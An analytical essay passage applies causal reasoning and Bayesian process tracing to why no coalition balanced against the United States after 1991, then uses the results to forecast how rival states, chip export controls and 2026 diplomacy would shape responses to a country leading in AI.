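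Halpern and Pearl then change the story so that the forest burns only if both arsonists drop matches. Their definition again counts each match as a cause, although removing one would now save the forest. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a later definition by Halpern that keeps all other conditions as they actually were. Under that definition, when either match would have been enough, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Scholars could therefore agree that nuclear weapons, American power and American restraint were all causes, or keep arguing about the word "cause", without knowing what would happen if one of the three disappeared.

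Philosophers call it preemption when one sufficient cause acts before another can. In a second example from Halpern and Pearl, two fires approach a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Fire A caused the damage even though fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, observes that the exact meaning of both preemption and overdetermination tends to be elusive, but the difference matters here because preemption leaves evidence. If European governments saw no American threat, they never considered whether they could afford to match American power, so the cost, though real, played no part in their decisions. Cabinet papers and defence plans could confirm this, even though a coalition might also have failed to form if those governments had seen a threat.

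### Eight combinations and three possible rules

Each of the three causes can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Under rule A, any one cause is enough to prevent a coalition, while under rule B all three are needed. Under Monteiro's rule, nuclear security is enough as long as the United States accommodates other powers' growth and the regional status quo, whatever the size of the power gap. In the table, this accommodation counts as perceived restraint, although a government might distrust the United States even while being accommodated.

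| Nuclear security | Large power gap | Perceived restraint | Rule A | Rule B | Monteiro's rule | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No coalition | No coalition | No balancing | Early 1990s: no coalition |
| Yes | Yes | No | No coalition | Coalition | Balancing | Russia and China in 1999: no alliance |
| Yes | No | Yes | No coalition | Coalition | No balancing | None |
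| Yes | No | No | No coalition | Coalition | Balancing | Britain and France facing the Soviet Union in the 1970s: stayed allied |
| No | Yes | Yes | No coalition | Coalition | Balancing | Britain's naval lead in the nineteenth century: no coalition |
| No | Yes | No | No coalition | Coalition | Balancing | Soviet Union in 1945–49: armed against the United States |
| No | No | Yes | No coalition | Coalition | Balancing | None |
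| No | No | No | Coalition | Coalition | Balancing | Napoleon and Hitler: coalitions |

Rules A and B agree only in the top and bottom rows, so we cannot use the early 1990s to choose between them. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro makes a related complaint about scholars who expected American decline and those who expected lasting American primacy. Both sides could point to supporting data, and he calls their arguments "empirically equivalent" because neither had specified its theory fully enough.

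Two of the six rows where the rules disagree have no clear case, and the other four have imperfect ones. These imperfect cases still count against both rules in their pure form. Rule B predicts an alliance between Russia and China once they had lost trust in the United States, and a coalition against Britain's navy, but neither formed. Its defenders could say that a coalition strong enough to matter needed several American allies, which still trusted Washington in 1999. Rule A does not easily explain why the Soviet Union armed against a much richer rival, or why Britain and France stayed in an alliance after they had nuclear submarines. Its defenders could reply that the Soviet army made up for the gap in wealth, which would move that case to the bottom row, and that the Western alliance was older than the British and French bombs.

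Russia in the 1990s is an awkward case for Monteiro's rule. Jeffrey Taliaferro, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that Monteiro classifies American strategy in Europe from 1991 to 2000 as "offensive dominance", meaning an attempt to change the regional status quo further in America's favour. By that classification, the United States did not accommodate Russia at any point in the decade, so Russia should have balanced against it. Instead, Russia's orders for new weapons collapsed. Monteiro could fairly answer that the rule applies to rising major powers and that Russia was declining, but that leaves almost no state except China to test the rule on.

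The table also assumes that each cause can change while the others stay the same. But without nuclear weapons, other governments might also see the United States as less restrained. Distance may also make the United States seem restrained, and adding it as a fourth cause would double the table to sixteen rows. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a slightly different one. They think people should argue about which model describes the world better, which here means arguing about which causes belong in the table.

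### How far one piece of evidence should move an opinion

With so few rows observed, much depends on evidence about how particular governments made their decisions. Political scientists call the study of such evidence process tracing. Stephen Van Evera named its tests in 1997, and the names are still in use. James Mahoney describes the two main tests, the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing one does not confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test gives a hypothesis decisive support, but failing one does not eliminate it.

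If benign intent explains the missing coalition, capable governments that did not balance should not have privately expected American attack or coercion. The explanation passes this hoop test for most of Europe and fails it for China. The Chinese Party texts are close to a smoking gun for preponderance, because in them leaders privately gave American strength as their reason for holding back. Van Evera also named straw-in-the-wind tests, which give weak evidence whether an explanation passes or fails, and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and exclude the rest. A low German defence budget is a straw in the wind, and nobody has found doubly decisive evidence about why no coalition formed.

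Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, replaces these categories with degrees, using Bayes's rule for revising probabilities. Suppose a scholar thinks an explanation is 40 percent likely to be true. A certain document has a 20 percent chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. Finding the document raises the probability to 0.08 divided by 0.11, or 73 percent. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36 percent. Finding the document is four times as probable if the explanation is true as if it is false. This figure, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favors one explanation over another.

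Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, measure this ratio in decibels by taking ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of four comes to 6 decibels. They suggest that decisive evidence should reach about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one, so they consider Bennett's document far too weak to call a smoking gun.

Fairfield and Charman also insist on comparing explanations that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Their example is Tannenwald's research on another event that did not happen, the use of nuclear weapons since 1945. The rival explanations are deterrence, the weapons' lack of military usefulness and a moral taboo. Andrew Bennett first gave the taboo a 40 percent chance and the other two a combined 60. Fairfield and Charman would give each a third, because all three seemed equally plausible at first. Explanations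 that can be true together must first be reworded so that only one can be true, for example as "mostly deterrence" or "both in equal measure". *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) returns to this requirement in answering doubts about how to apply the method.

### A worked example: the Iraq war

A similar calculation works for the missing coalition. Under each of the first three hypotheses, removing one particular cause would have produced a coalition, but removing either of the others would not. Under the fourth, removing any single cause would have changed nothing. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.25. The evidence is that no coalition formed after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when trust in the United States fell but its power and other states' nuclear forces stayed about the same.

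If restraint was decisive, the absence of a coalition after 2003 was somewhat surprising, so the example gives it a probability of 0.3. Under each of the other hypotheses it was expected, so its probability is 0.9. These numbers are illustrative. The formula in the textbook chapter *Bayesian Answers* multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products, which here is 0.75.

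| Hypothesis | Start | Probability of no coalition after 2003 | Product | Result | Result with 0.6 instead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only removing nuclear security would have produced a coalition | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Only removing the power gap would have | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Only removing perceived restraint would have | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
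| No single removal would have | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Restraint falls to 0.10 and the other three hypotheses rise to 0.30 each. Those three are still tied because only trust changed in 2003. The nuclear security hypothesis gained five percentage points even though the war provided no evidence about nuclear weapons.

The last column accounts for trust having fallen only partly. With a likelihood of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the probability of restraint ends at about 0.18. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 (nearly 5 decibels) to 1.5 (less than 2 decibels). A reader who fully accepts Lieber and Alexander's view that the major powers never felt threatened would use 0.9, and the war would then leave the probabilities unchanged.

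The choice of hypotheses also affects the result. The four in the table omit every rule under which more than one removal would have produced a coalition, including rule B and Monteiro's rule. A complete list has eight hypotheses, one for every possible set of decisive causes. Suppose each starts at one-eighth, and the evidence has a probability of 0.3 under the four that include restraint and 0.9 under the others. The probability that restraint was decisive, alone or with other causes, then starts at 0.50, twice its starting value in the shorter list, and falls to 0.25 given the evidence. Rule A, under which no single removal matters, rises from 0.125 to about 0.19, while rule B and Monteiro's rule fall to about 0.06 each.

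Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is in good part arbitrary, and Bennett cites scholars who think it creates a false sense of precision. When applied to the missing coalition, the calculation is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who draw different lessons from the Iraq war may find that they disagree only about how frightened the French government was, a question historians can investigate.

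### The results of the comparisons

The next table combines the comparisons of states, eras and moments of change. "For" and "against" refer to each explanation as an account of the states in that row. The ratings are judgements. As a rough guide, weak evidence is up to twice as likely under one view as under its rival, moderate evidence two to five times, and strong evidence more than five times. Even the strong entries may be far from decisive, since a ratio of five is only 7 decibels.

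| Comparison | Result | Nuclear | Preponderance | Benign intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1991–2008 | Relied on nuclear weapons and sought no defence pact with China | For, moderate | For, weak | Against, moderate |
| China, 1989–2008 | Distrusted the United States and postponed a challenge because of its power | Little either way | For, strong | Against, strong |
| Western Europe and Japan, 1991–2008 | Could have competed but made no attempt | Little either way | Against, weak | For, moderate |
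| Sweden, Brazil and South Africa | Did not balance, with neither the bomb nor American protection | Against, weak | Little either way | For, weak |
| Small hostile states | Some sought their own deterrent, and none found a sponsor | For, weak | Against, weak | For, weak |
| Leading sea powers before 1945 | Rarely faced hostile coalitions | Against, moderate | For, weak | For, weak |
| Britain and France in the Cold War | Kept their allies after their arsenals became secure | Against, moderate | Little either way | Little either way |
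| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Armed against a much richer rival | For, weak | Against, moderate | For, weak |
| Iraq war, 2003 | Trust fell and military effort did not rise | Little either way | Little either way | Against, weak |
| American allies, 2025–26 | Resisted briefly over Greenland but formed no military bloc | Little either way | Mixed | For, weak |
| Narrowing power gap since 2008 | China bought aircraft carriers but kept its military share of output steady | Against, weak | For, weak | Little either way |
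| Threats to retaliatory forces since 2002 | Russia repaired its deterrent before it looked for partners, and China responded late | For, moderate | Little either way | Little either way |

Counting the entries against the nuclear explanation is not enough, because some are evidence that a cause was not necessary and others that it was not sufficient. Under rule A, nuclear weapons are one of several things that would each have been enough, so Britain's long naval lead is evidence against rule B but not against rule A. The Cold War alliances of Britain and France are evidence against rule A instead.

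The Chinese texts are directly relevant to which cause affected the decision, even if another cause would have produced the same restraint. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a source made a statement, then asking how likely the source would be to make it if each explanation were true. By that standard, private Chinese discussions of American strength are better evidence than Russia's published doctrines.

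Evidence that fits an explanation can still lower its probability if it fits a rival better, as Bennett points out. Low European defence spending after 1991 is compatible with preponderance, since governments do not spend money on a hopeless contest. But such low spending is more likely if they saw no contest, so it shifts some probability from preponderance to benign intent. Weak evidence can also accumulate. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely under one explanation as under its rival, would together reach 30 decibels. No column in the table has ten entries that favour one explanation, and the entries in each column concern different states and are not fully independent.

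### Common errors

Four errors are common in arguments about the missing coalition, and a reader can learn to recognise each of them.

- Some writers count an observation that all three explanations predict. The failure of Britain and France to balance after 1991, for example, has a likelihood ratio of about one and should leave every probability where it was. The error shows when a writer explains how well an observation fits a favoured explanation and never asks how well it fits the others.

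- Others count dependent evidence twice. Bennett notes that a piece of evidence wholly determined by another adds nothing. France, Germany and Belgium coordinated their opposition to the Iraq war. If the worked example treated their inaction as three independent observations, each with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, restraint would fall to about 0.01 instead of 0.10. The error shows when a long list of supporting facts leads back to one decision, one dataset or one speech.

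- It is also easy to change the definition of balancing midway. A preponderance theorist might argue that nobody has balanced because the American lead is so large, and then cite China's military build-up as proof that balancing begins when the lead shrinks. The argument uses a demanding definition in its first half and a loose one in its second. The error shows when the same Chinese submarines count as balancing on one page and as regional defence on another.

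- Finally, many accounts assume one cause for all states. The error shows when a conclusion about "the major powers" is based on evidence from one of them. Chinese documents cannot explain German policy, and European trust cannot explain Chinese caution.

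## Predicting how states would respond to a country that leads in AI

A country could lead in AI by having more capable systems than its rivals, more chips to run them on, or both. The United States is the most likely leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how Washington could reassure its rivals, notes that the United States already has several advantages in AI development and that a small early lead may compound into a much larger one. Whether other major powers would form a coalition against such a leader depends partly on why they didn't form one against the United States after 1991.

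### What each explanation predicts

If overwhelming American power prevented a coalition, rivals will resist an AI leader only while they think they can catch up. Opposition would be strongest early, when rivals were perhaps a year behind and could hope to close the gap by building chip factories or pooling their research. It would fade if the lead kept growing and the leader turned it into wealth and military strength. This would give an ambitious leader a reason to extend its lead quickly and its rivals a reason to act before they fell too far behind.

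If nuclear weapons prevented a coalition, the size of a country's AI lead matters less than its effect on rivals' retaliatory forces. Russia and China could tolerate a leader whose AI made it much richer or gave it better drones. They would react sharply if AI allowed it to track their submarines, find their mobile missile launchers or intercept the few missiles that survived a first strike. Judging by Russia's behaviour after 2002, they would repair their nuclear forces first and look for allies later, if at all.

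If benign intent prevented a coalition against the United States, other states' response to a leader in AI would depend on its conduct. The leader could become very strong without alarming many of them if it made no new demands, but using its lead to extract concessions would alarm even its allies. It could promise restraint, but other governments would want to verify the promise, which is harder for AI than for most weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but a government could copy a model or retrain it for military use with no outward sign.

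### Three scenarios

If the leading country showed restraint and left its rivals' nuclear forces secure, it would belong in the same row of the eight-row table as the United States in the early 1990s, where all three explanations predict calm. The scenarios below are less reassuring. In each, one country has a large lead in AI, and the question is how a nuclear-armed major power would respond.

| Scenario | Nuclear security | Large power gap | Perceived restraint | Precedent since 1991 | Preponderance | Nuclear, simple form | Benign intent |
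|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The leader coerces others, but their nuclear forces stay secure | Yes | Yes | No | Russia and China in 1999 | No coalition | No coalition | Resistance |
| 2. The leader seems restrained, but its AI endangers others' nuclear forces | No | Yes | Yes | **None** | No coalition | Sharp reaction | No coalition |
| 3. The leader coerces others and endangers their nuclear forces | No | Yes | No | **No clear case** | No coalition | Sharp reaction | Resistance |

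Unlike the simple form, Monteiro's version of the nuclear explanation predicts balancing in the first scenario if the coercion obstructs a rival's growth or upsets the status quo in its region.

The third scenario most resembles the Soviet Union's position under the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. By the stricter standard for deterrence, China in the 1990s also belongs in that row, and it mostly waited, as the preponderance explanation predicts. But China had never had a secure nuclear force to lose, and a government that suddenly lost one might be much less willing to wait.

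The second scenario would best distinguish the nuclear explanation from the other two, but it may not last. Major powers probably trusted the United States after 1991 partly because they were confident it could not disarm them. A government that lost this confidence might soon reinterpret the leading country's intentions, which would turn the second scenario into the third.

### Why the years after 1991 may be a poor guide

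Even if historians could establish why no coalition formed against the United States, an AI lead might develop too quickly for the answer to matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI systems began to improve very rapidly. By contrast, France and Russia took four years to bring their alliance into force after Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse.

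How quickly a country's lead in AI would grow depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be close to doing so. Rhodium Group leaves open whether this would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have more gradual effects. If the effects are gradual, other governments will have time to observe the lead and respond, and the period after 1991 will be a better guide to what they would do.

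Governments may also misjudge the lead. Foreign analysts could count American aircraft carriers in 1995, but a developer can keep its best AI system secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely. It would also mean that no coalition formed, for a reason other than nuclear deterrence, the leading country's power or its perceived restraint. A government might instead overestimate a rival's system and attack a project that posed little danger.

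Finally, rivals may have better options than an alliance. After 1991 the American lead rested on a whole economy and a large military, which no other country could steal or secretly disable. An AI lead might rest on a few data centres and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. One country could copy the weights or sabotage the data centres alone, so the absence of an alliance would be much weaker evidence that rivals had accepted the lead.

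### What writers on AI expect rivals to do

The central prediction of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is that if a state sought a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was complete. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the project would threaten the rivals' survival, because the state could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

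Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious attacks. A rival would begin with espionage, then secretly degrade the training of a model or make its chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems through the internet and, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the building. They doubt that a state could protect itself by moving its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

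This argument relies mainly on the nuclear explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence as well. The simple nuclear explanation predicts that secure nuclear powers would tolerate subnuclear dominance but resist a strategic monopoly. But Hendrycks and colleagues also make the much broader claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Russia and China lived with a very large disadvantage in conventional military power for nearly two decades after 1991. The broader claim is plausible only if rivals believe that a large AI lead will eventually endanger their nuclear forces too.

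The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* are also less alarming than they appear. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, although it was far stronger than both. A state considering missile strikes on American data centres would have even more reason to hold back, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The forecast is more convincing about theft and covert sabotage, which carry less risk of war.

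These milder attacks may not always be available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects could become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Rivals could then threaten only missile attacks, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also argues that leaders might risk nuclear war to stop a rival, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They would be most likely to do so if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

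How states would respond to a country that leads in AI depends largely on whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think it probably cannot (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, 80000_Hours, 2026). They agree that if it did, one state could threaten and dominate its adversaries as no state can today. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarises a further warning that even with deterrence intact, AI could cause arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and leave leaders very little time to respond to an apparent attack. On this view, a country that leads in AI should expect its rivals to expand and disperse their nuclear forces, whether or not they have allies.

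Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried than Winter-Levy and Lalwani that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. They disagree mainly on the technical question of how well AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, disable the networks that command them and improve missile defences. Anyone who accepts the nuclear explanation should watch these capabilities more closely than general measures of AI progress.

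A decisive strategic advantage is closer to the preponderance explanation. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines it as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the view that a leader could pass a point after which it would keep or widen its lead. For examples of how AI might produce such an advantage, it cites Aschenbrenner and a paper from the research organisation RAND, *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*. If such a point exists, the preponderance explanation implies that rivals have to resist before the leader reaches it.

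*Demonstrating Restraint* itself relies on benign intent. It accepts, citing RAND research by Burdette and colleagues, that rivals might start a preventive conflict, and it looks for ways to reassure them. Its proposals include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI systems from gaining certain capabilities. It also considers changing the American government's rules on staffing, internal use of AI and war powers.

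These proposals would be largely unnecessary if preponderance fully explained why no coalition formed, since a leading country would only have to get far enough ahead. Foreign governments could also verify some of the proposals more easily than others. A law limiting the president's war powers is public, though a later Congress could repeal it. Publishing a specification for one model would not assure other countries about a second model that the government keeps secret.

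### What governments are doing now

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes a gap in chip export controls that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use advanced AI chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

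China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for consultation.

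The rule took effect on the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that China's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, and that analysts thought Beijing was in no hurry to meet American demands. China was still exporting much less of its rare-earth minerals than before the trade war escalated in 2025. Important industries need these minerals, so holding them back lets China pressure the United States without military effort.

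Putin joined Trump and Xi that day for their countries' first three-way talks, which covered nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Trump and Xi had already agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' September report, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. If the benign-intent explanation is right, agreements of this kind are worth making, although outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a military was keeping the promise.

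China's most important response may be its effort to make its own chips. Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip it can buy with a licence, as it tried to build a domestic alternative. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying China is "probably many years behind", though he has reason to say so because his government is defending its chip controls.

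Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would raise the American advantage in computing power over Chinese firms from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the advantage would reach 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but fall to 5 times if it grew quickly. Under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. The controls therefore widen the lead in the short term, when preponderance theorists would expect resistance to be strongest, and give China more reason to end its dependence. Building chip factories meets none of the military tests of balancing, but it would make military competition easier later.

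Some governments are joining the leader. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This fits the older pattern in which great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

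Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed it, so it could look like the beginning of resistance by smaller powers. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. They committed to common methods of evaluating advanced AI, clearer responsibility for harm, and shared warnings about serious incidents.

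But the Paris Call contains no military commitments and does not single out the United States. Nine companies also signed it, including the American firms Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Most of the governments that signed are American allies asking for more oversight of a technology whose leading developers are mostly American. The episode is very weak evidence of balancing, but it does show some demand for promises that outsiders can check, which matters to the benign-intent explanation.

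### Do chip controls break Monteiro's condition?

Monteiro set out the condition about economic growth in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, so applying the condition to those controls is an inference.

The controls arguably break the condition because China needs advanced chips for much more than weapons. According to Morrison Foerster, the long-term American aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop advanced AI for both military and civilian purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect chips to become a main source of economic strength as AI takes over more work. If they are right, restricting China's access to chips would eventually limit growth across its whole economy.

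However, the controls cover only a small part of China's trade. Bessent said the United States wanted to reduce its risks, not separate the two economies, and China has declined to buy many of the chips still on offer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions. Beijing has little reason to find that reassuring, since it objects to the existing restrictions.

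The controls probably already violate Monteiro's condition partly. They would violate it clearly if AI became a main source of growth and China still could not make enough chips. His theory would then predict that China would build up conventional forces beyond what deterrence requires. The share of Chinese output spent on the military had not risen by 2025, perhaps because Chinese leaders do not yet regard the controls as a serious threat to growth. China has responded mostly with industrial and diplomatic measures. This fits the benign-intent explanation somewhat better, because in Glaser's version a government directs its effort at the particular dispute that worries it.

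### A worked forecast

In the second scenario, the leader seems restrained but its AI endangers other countries' nuclear forces. We can use the weights from the Iraq example to estimate the probability that a military alliance including at least two major powers would form against the leader within five years. All the numbers are illustrative.

After the Iraq update, the hypothesis that only the loss of nuclear security would have produced a coalition had a weight of 0.30, and the other three hypotheses had a combined weight of 0.70. Suppose an alliance has a 50 percent chance of forming if the nuclear hypothesis is true, since rivals might fail to organise in time or might prefer sabotage, and a 5 percent chance under each of the others. The forecast is then 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.185, or about 19 percent.

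The table repeats the calculation with other weights. In the last column, the chance of an alliance under the nuclear hypothesis is 20 percent instead of 50, which suits a reader who thinks rivals would usually choose sabotage or repair their nuclear forces on their own.

| Source of the weights | Weight on nuclear security | Forecast at 50 percent | Forecast at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hypotheses, before the Iraq evidence | 0.25 | 16% | 9% |
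| Four hypotheses, with weaker Iraq evidence | 0.27 | 17% | 9% |
| Four hypotheses, after the full Iraq update | 0.30 | 19% | 10% |
| Complete list of eight hypotheses, after the update | 0.50 | 28% | 13% |
| A reader who doubts the nuclear explanation | 0.10 | 10% | 7% |
| A reader who strongly favours it | 0.80 | 41% | 17% |

The Iraq evidence hardly changes the forecast, which is reassuring because the war provided no evidence about nuclear security. The choice of hypotheses has a larger effect. Nuclear security is a decisive cause in four of the eight hypotheses on the complete list, so its weight is 0.50 both before and after the update. Using the shorter list means assuming that no two causes were decisive together, which lowers the forecast from 28 to 19 percent.

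The assumption about sabotage matters about as much, and there is little historical evidence for judging it because no major power since 1991 has clearly faced the second scenario. The leader could also be in danger even if an alliance is unlikely. Suppose the chance of some serious hostile response, whether an alliance, sabotage or a rapid nuclear build-up, is 90 percent under the nuclear hypothesis and 30 percent under the others. With the weights from the full Iraq update, the overall chance is 48 percent, more than twice the chance of an alliance.
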